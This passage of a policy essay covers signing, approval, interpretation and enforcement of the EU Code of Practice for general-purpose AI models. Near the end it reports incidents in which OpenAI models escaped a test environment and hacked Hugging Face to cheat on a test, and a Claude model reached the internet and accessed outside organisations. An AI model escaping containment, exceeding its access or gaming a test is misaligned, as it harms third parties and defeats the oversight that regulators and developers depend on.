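The chairs called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. CSET nearly agreed, writing that it sets a minimum standard "that goes far beyond current industry practices". CSET also expected work done to satisfy the Code to benefit users outside Europe, because training one of these models costs so much that a company is unlikely to build a separate one for the EU market. Its main criticism was the limited public disclosure, which it thought would significantly reduce outside scrutiny.

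Another argument in the chapter's favour is that the chairs mostly prescribed goals rather than methods, a distinction that a co-author of the Stelling study explains in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. Each commitment starts from a broad aim, such as keeping risks acceptable, and the detailed measures serve that aim. A company then gains little by meeting the letter of a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. The final text supports this reading, since signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim to assess and reduce systemic risk.

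But goals leave more to interpretation. Many of the duties depend on the phrase "state of the art", which the chairs define as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond "best practice". Best practice is what the providers themselves accept as the best available method, so a company can't justify weak tests by showing that its competitors' tests are just as weak. It is less clear who decides where the forefront is. For evaluations, the second draft set the standard as whatever most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best methods, but the chairs removed that standard.

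That gap was still open in the spring of 2026, when *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) proposed a way to fill it. According to The Future Society's summary of the memo, neither the Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art, who should determine this, or how to resolve competing claims. The memo would leave this to a continuing process among a wide range of experts. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair who helped write the Code's rules on assessing risk, is one of its 17 authors.

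## Signature, approval and enforcement

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and within about three weeks it had received the signatures and adequacy assessment it still needed. From then on, officials rather than the chairs interpreted the text, and in August 2026 those officials gained the power to fine companies for breaking the AI Act.

### Who signed

Twenty-six companies signed at first. They included large American developers such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and much smaller European ones such as Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. To sign, a company filled in a form committing it to "follow the Code of Practice" and emailed it to the AI Office. The form gave the company a right to opt out within a certain period.

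The list has since shrunk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a web page the Commission keeps updating, listed 21 names plus xAI by September 2026. At least four of the original signatories must therefore have left or been removed, and the page gives no reason. All six companies named above were still listed. The losses probably make little difference to the safety rules, which apply only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

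Meta refused to sign the code, as it had threatened to do since February 2025. It now has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. That could be difficult on safety, because its 2025 framework left out loss of control. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't among the signatories either.

### One code or three

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and the Act doesn't say whether signing that chapter alone helps a company demonstrate compliance. Article 56 allows a partial signature only in the opposite case, where a company whose models pose no systemic risk signs up to the ordinary duties and skips the safety ones. Signing one chapter might not help at all if the Code is a single document, but if the three chapters are really separate codes, xAI has signed one of them.

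The Commission has treated the code both as a single document and as three separate chapters. It spoke of one code throughout the drafting, and the signature form commits a company to all of it. But it published three "separately authored" chapters, and under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of signing only for that chapter. The Commission applied this rule to xAI, which has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means".

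Peukert, the copyright co-chair, concludes that there are in practice three codes, and that a company could also sign only the transparency or the copyright chapter. He doubts that a court will ever have to decide whether partial signing is valid, since companies benefit from it and the Commission accepts it. He is probably right, as a publisher in dispute with xAI would gain little from challenging its signature when the Act's copyright duties apply to xAI anyway.

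The split probably helped the safety rules, because companies resisted the copyright chapter most and a developer that had to accept all three chapters might have refused them all.

### What counted as approval

The AI Office and the AI Board published their adequacy assessments on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began. However, the Act let companies rely on an "approved" code, and under the 2024 text of Article 56 that might have meant either a code assessed as adequate or one the Commission had given general validity through an implementing act. Only the passage on implementing acts used the word "approve", and the Commission never adopted such an act for this Code, so on a literal reading signatories had no approved code to rely on.

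The Commission's position was inconsistent. Its questions and answers on the Code seemed to make the legal benefit depend on an implementing act, but its guidelines, published eight days after the Code, stated that companies could rely on a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate.

Peukert prefers the guidelines' position. He points out that the EU's data protection law, which seems to have influenced the wording of Article 56, also separates approving a code from the bigger step of giving it general validity. This reading gives distinct purposes to two procedures that would otherwise overlap, though Peukert has some interest in the Code having legal effect, since he wrote part of it.

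The Digital Omnibus abolished that kind of implementing act, so this dispute no longer matters much. Lawyers could still argue about whether signatories were entitled to rely on the Code during its first year, but the answer would make little difference, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking these duties until 2 August 2026.

### Who interprets the text now

The chairs can't simply tell a company what they meant by a measure, because they signed confidentiality declarations. The Act gives them no role after publication. Some have stayed involved as scholars, such as Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the 2026 memo on how to determine the state of the art. The AI Office now officially interprets the code, with help from the signatories.

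#### The signatories' taskforce

Signatories set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. It has met since January 2026 and has discussed topics including how companies forecast risks and how they should deal with manipulation. Its members are the signatories, so the groups that complained about the provider workshops have no seat.

At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). These clauses in a company's safety framework cover what it may do when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. For example, a developer might have promised not to release a model that can break into well-defended networks until it has certain safeguards. If a rival released such a model without those safeguards, a marginal-risk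 clause might let the developer release its own model before the safeguards were ready, because the danger would already exist.

This is hard to reconcile with the promise to proceed only if a model's risks are acceptable. But each signatory writes its own test of acceptable risk and can include the exception in it. The AI Office told signatories that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. It therefore tolerates them, and the companies and the Office will have to work out later which circumstances are exceptional. If every developer had such a clause and applied it loosely, the least careful company could set the standard for the others.

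The Office also explained at that meeting how data on the use of released models can help companies assess systemic risk. A few weeks later, it asked companies about the same subject in its first formal requests.

#### Scoring the outside evaluators

The chairs let companies choose their own external evaluators and didn't say exactly how financially independent the evaluators must be. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented it to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026.

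The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, states that evaluators should know the risk area they are testing, have the skills to test models, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts welcomed the proposal but suggested clarifications, including on the difficult question of how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office describes the report as its current view and may change it as the field develops.

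Scores of this kind would reduce a company's freedom to choose its evaluator. A developer could presumably still hire a low-scoring firm, but it has to explain its choice to the office that designed the scale.

On 27 November the Office went further and invited proposals on "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders get much the same access as an employee to a company's unreleased models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, for a workshop in January 2027, asks what evaluators should be allowed to see and publish, and whether a regulator should grade them. The chairs had asked for much less, and thought 20 business days was enough for most tests.

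The workshop is meant to establish the state of the art in such evaluations, and many duties in the chapter depend on the state of the art. The Office has only asked questions so far, but if embedded evaluation came to count as state of the art, the Office could start to expect it from the leading developers without anyone amending the Code.

#### Who is responsible inside a company

On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8, which covers how a company divides responsibility for systemic risk. The report concentrates on the measure that requires companies to assign four tasks: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. It identifies this measure as the part most in need of clarification.

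The report interprets the commitment much as a court would interpret a statute, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies *effet utile*, the principle that a reader should prefer the interpretation that gives a rule practical effect. It then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist.

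This is a little odd treatment for a voluntary text that no lawyer drafted. The chairs also let companies organise themselves differently from the model in the Code. A checklist published by the Commission isn't binding either, but a cautious compliance department will probably follow it, so the model may become more standard than the chairs made it.

### Enforcement from August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to take specific measures, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 people. That is a small team to check the safety claims of companies that release several major models a year, but the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser. Since June it has also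 had the help of the Act's Scientific Panel, whose independent experts can issue alerts about systemic risks.

The Omnibus has also given the Office more work. When the EU institutions agreed on it in May, the Commission expected it to strengthen the Office's powers over certain AI systems, including some built on general-purpose models, according to *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. The chairs' rules deal with models. During the drafting, companies had complained that some dangers, such as manipulation, depend on the finished product. The Office may now be able to examine both the models and the products built on them.

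Companies prepared for the date in public. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. OpenAI did this in the same month that it admitted its models had hacked another company.

#### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Now the Office expected companies to have their documentation ready, and either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on Article 55.

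Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests but would not name them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Not every provider got one, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. She said the questions covered:

- how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
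- how much access they give to external evaluators, and what they do with safety advice from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

All three subjects appear in the chairs' chapter, and the first includes their idea that a model might try to steal itself.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It picked those that hadn't published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Only 21 companies had signed the copyright chapter by September, so at least about a third of those asked can't have signed it.

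A company that doesn't answer gets another request and can then be fined for its silence. The Commission's powers all come from the Act, and a company can't be fined merely for breaking a promise in the Code. The Code matters more for the content of the questions:

| Subject of the questions | Basis in the Act | Part played by the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the model | Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity | Sets out what attackers the company must withstand |
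| External evaluators | Article 55 requires evaluations but not outsiders | Makes outside testing the normal rule |
| Monitoring after release | Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's use | Describes how to monitor |
| Training-data summary | Article 53 | None, since the AI Office wrote the template |
| Copyright policy | Article 53 | Sets out measures for those that signed the chapter |

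The Code has changed the most on external evaluation. During the drafting, companies cited the Act's preamble to argue that they could choose between internal and external tests. In its October report, the AI Office described external evaluators as a key element of what Article 55 sets out and said the Code only supplies the details. A company that has not signed the Code could still contest this, and Meta would be an obvious candidate.

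The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a reporting channel for companies that build on the models, and a whistleblower tool, which the chairs had asked for when the Code came out.

#### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first real test came from two incidents in the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. According to Stan, they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

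Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the questions, some of which the Scientific Panel contributed. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

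*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence is that the Act exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers quoted in October thought this put testing out of the Act's reach. But Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives them some support, because its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks extends to risks from a model's development. The Commission's case looks stronger for a model already on the market, as OpenAI's flagship presumably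 was, than for one the company had never released.

The position is clearer under the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the safety chapter, in which companies promise to isolate their models so the models can't copy themselves elsewhere, and not to use a model internally while its risks are unacceptable. An escape from a test environment is close to what the chairs had in mind when they kept loss of control on the mandatory list. But if the exemption covers the tests, the Commission can't fine companies for breaking these promises and can only trust them less.

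Timing is also a problem for the Commission, which had promised to treat incomplete implementation of the Code leniently until August 2026. OpenAI's models broke out before then, which may be why the questions focus so heavily on what the companies have changed since. A company that learned of the danger in July and was still running similar tests the same way in the autumn would have a much weaker excuse.

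In an open letter in November, the campaign groups The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French CeSIA called on the Commission to enforce both the Act and the Code fully, up to fining companies and removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission had to ask the companies how many incidents there had been, which supports the groups' point about relying on self-declaration.

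### The review and the second code

The Commission expects to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. The Act doesn't oblige the Commission to bring back the 13 experts or to use any outside drafters. Companies can again refuse to sign, so they will have the same bargaining power as before. The member states will have less, because the Board will only advise on whether the new version is adequate.

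Debate over the list of risks is likely to resume. The Scientific Panel's first work covers the chairs' four specified risks, along with evaluations and "socio-technical risks", which could include discrimination. The critics are also in a better position than in 2025. In November the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents outside interests, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera as one of its two co-chairs. She works at the European office of the Centre for Democracy and Technology, which had written the fullest criticism of the decision to treat discrimination as an optional risk. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it named threats to fundamental rights among the risks that the most advanced developers must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A press announcement isn't a legal interpretation, but companies that left discrimination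 off their lists may have to explain why.

The AI Office had already reused the expert-led method by then. Article 50 of the Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content and label deepfakes, and provides for a code of practice to help them comply. Working groups led by independent experts drafted this code in essentially the same way as the first, and their representatives reported to MEPs as the 13 had done, according to the European Parliament.

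More than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code by the end of July 2026, roughly seven times as many as first signed the Code on general-purpose models. This is little evidence of which text is better, since far more companies generate or publish content with AI than develop general-purpose models. Signatories of the labelling code also did not have to let outsiders test their most valuable product or accept rules on when they could release it.
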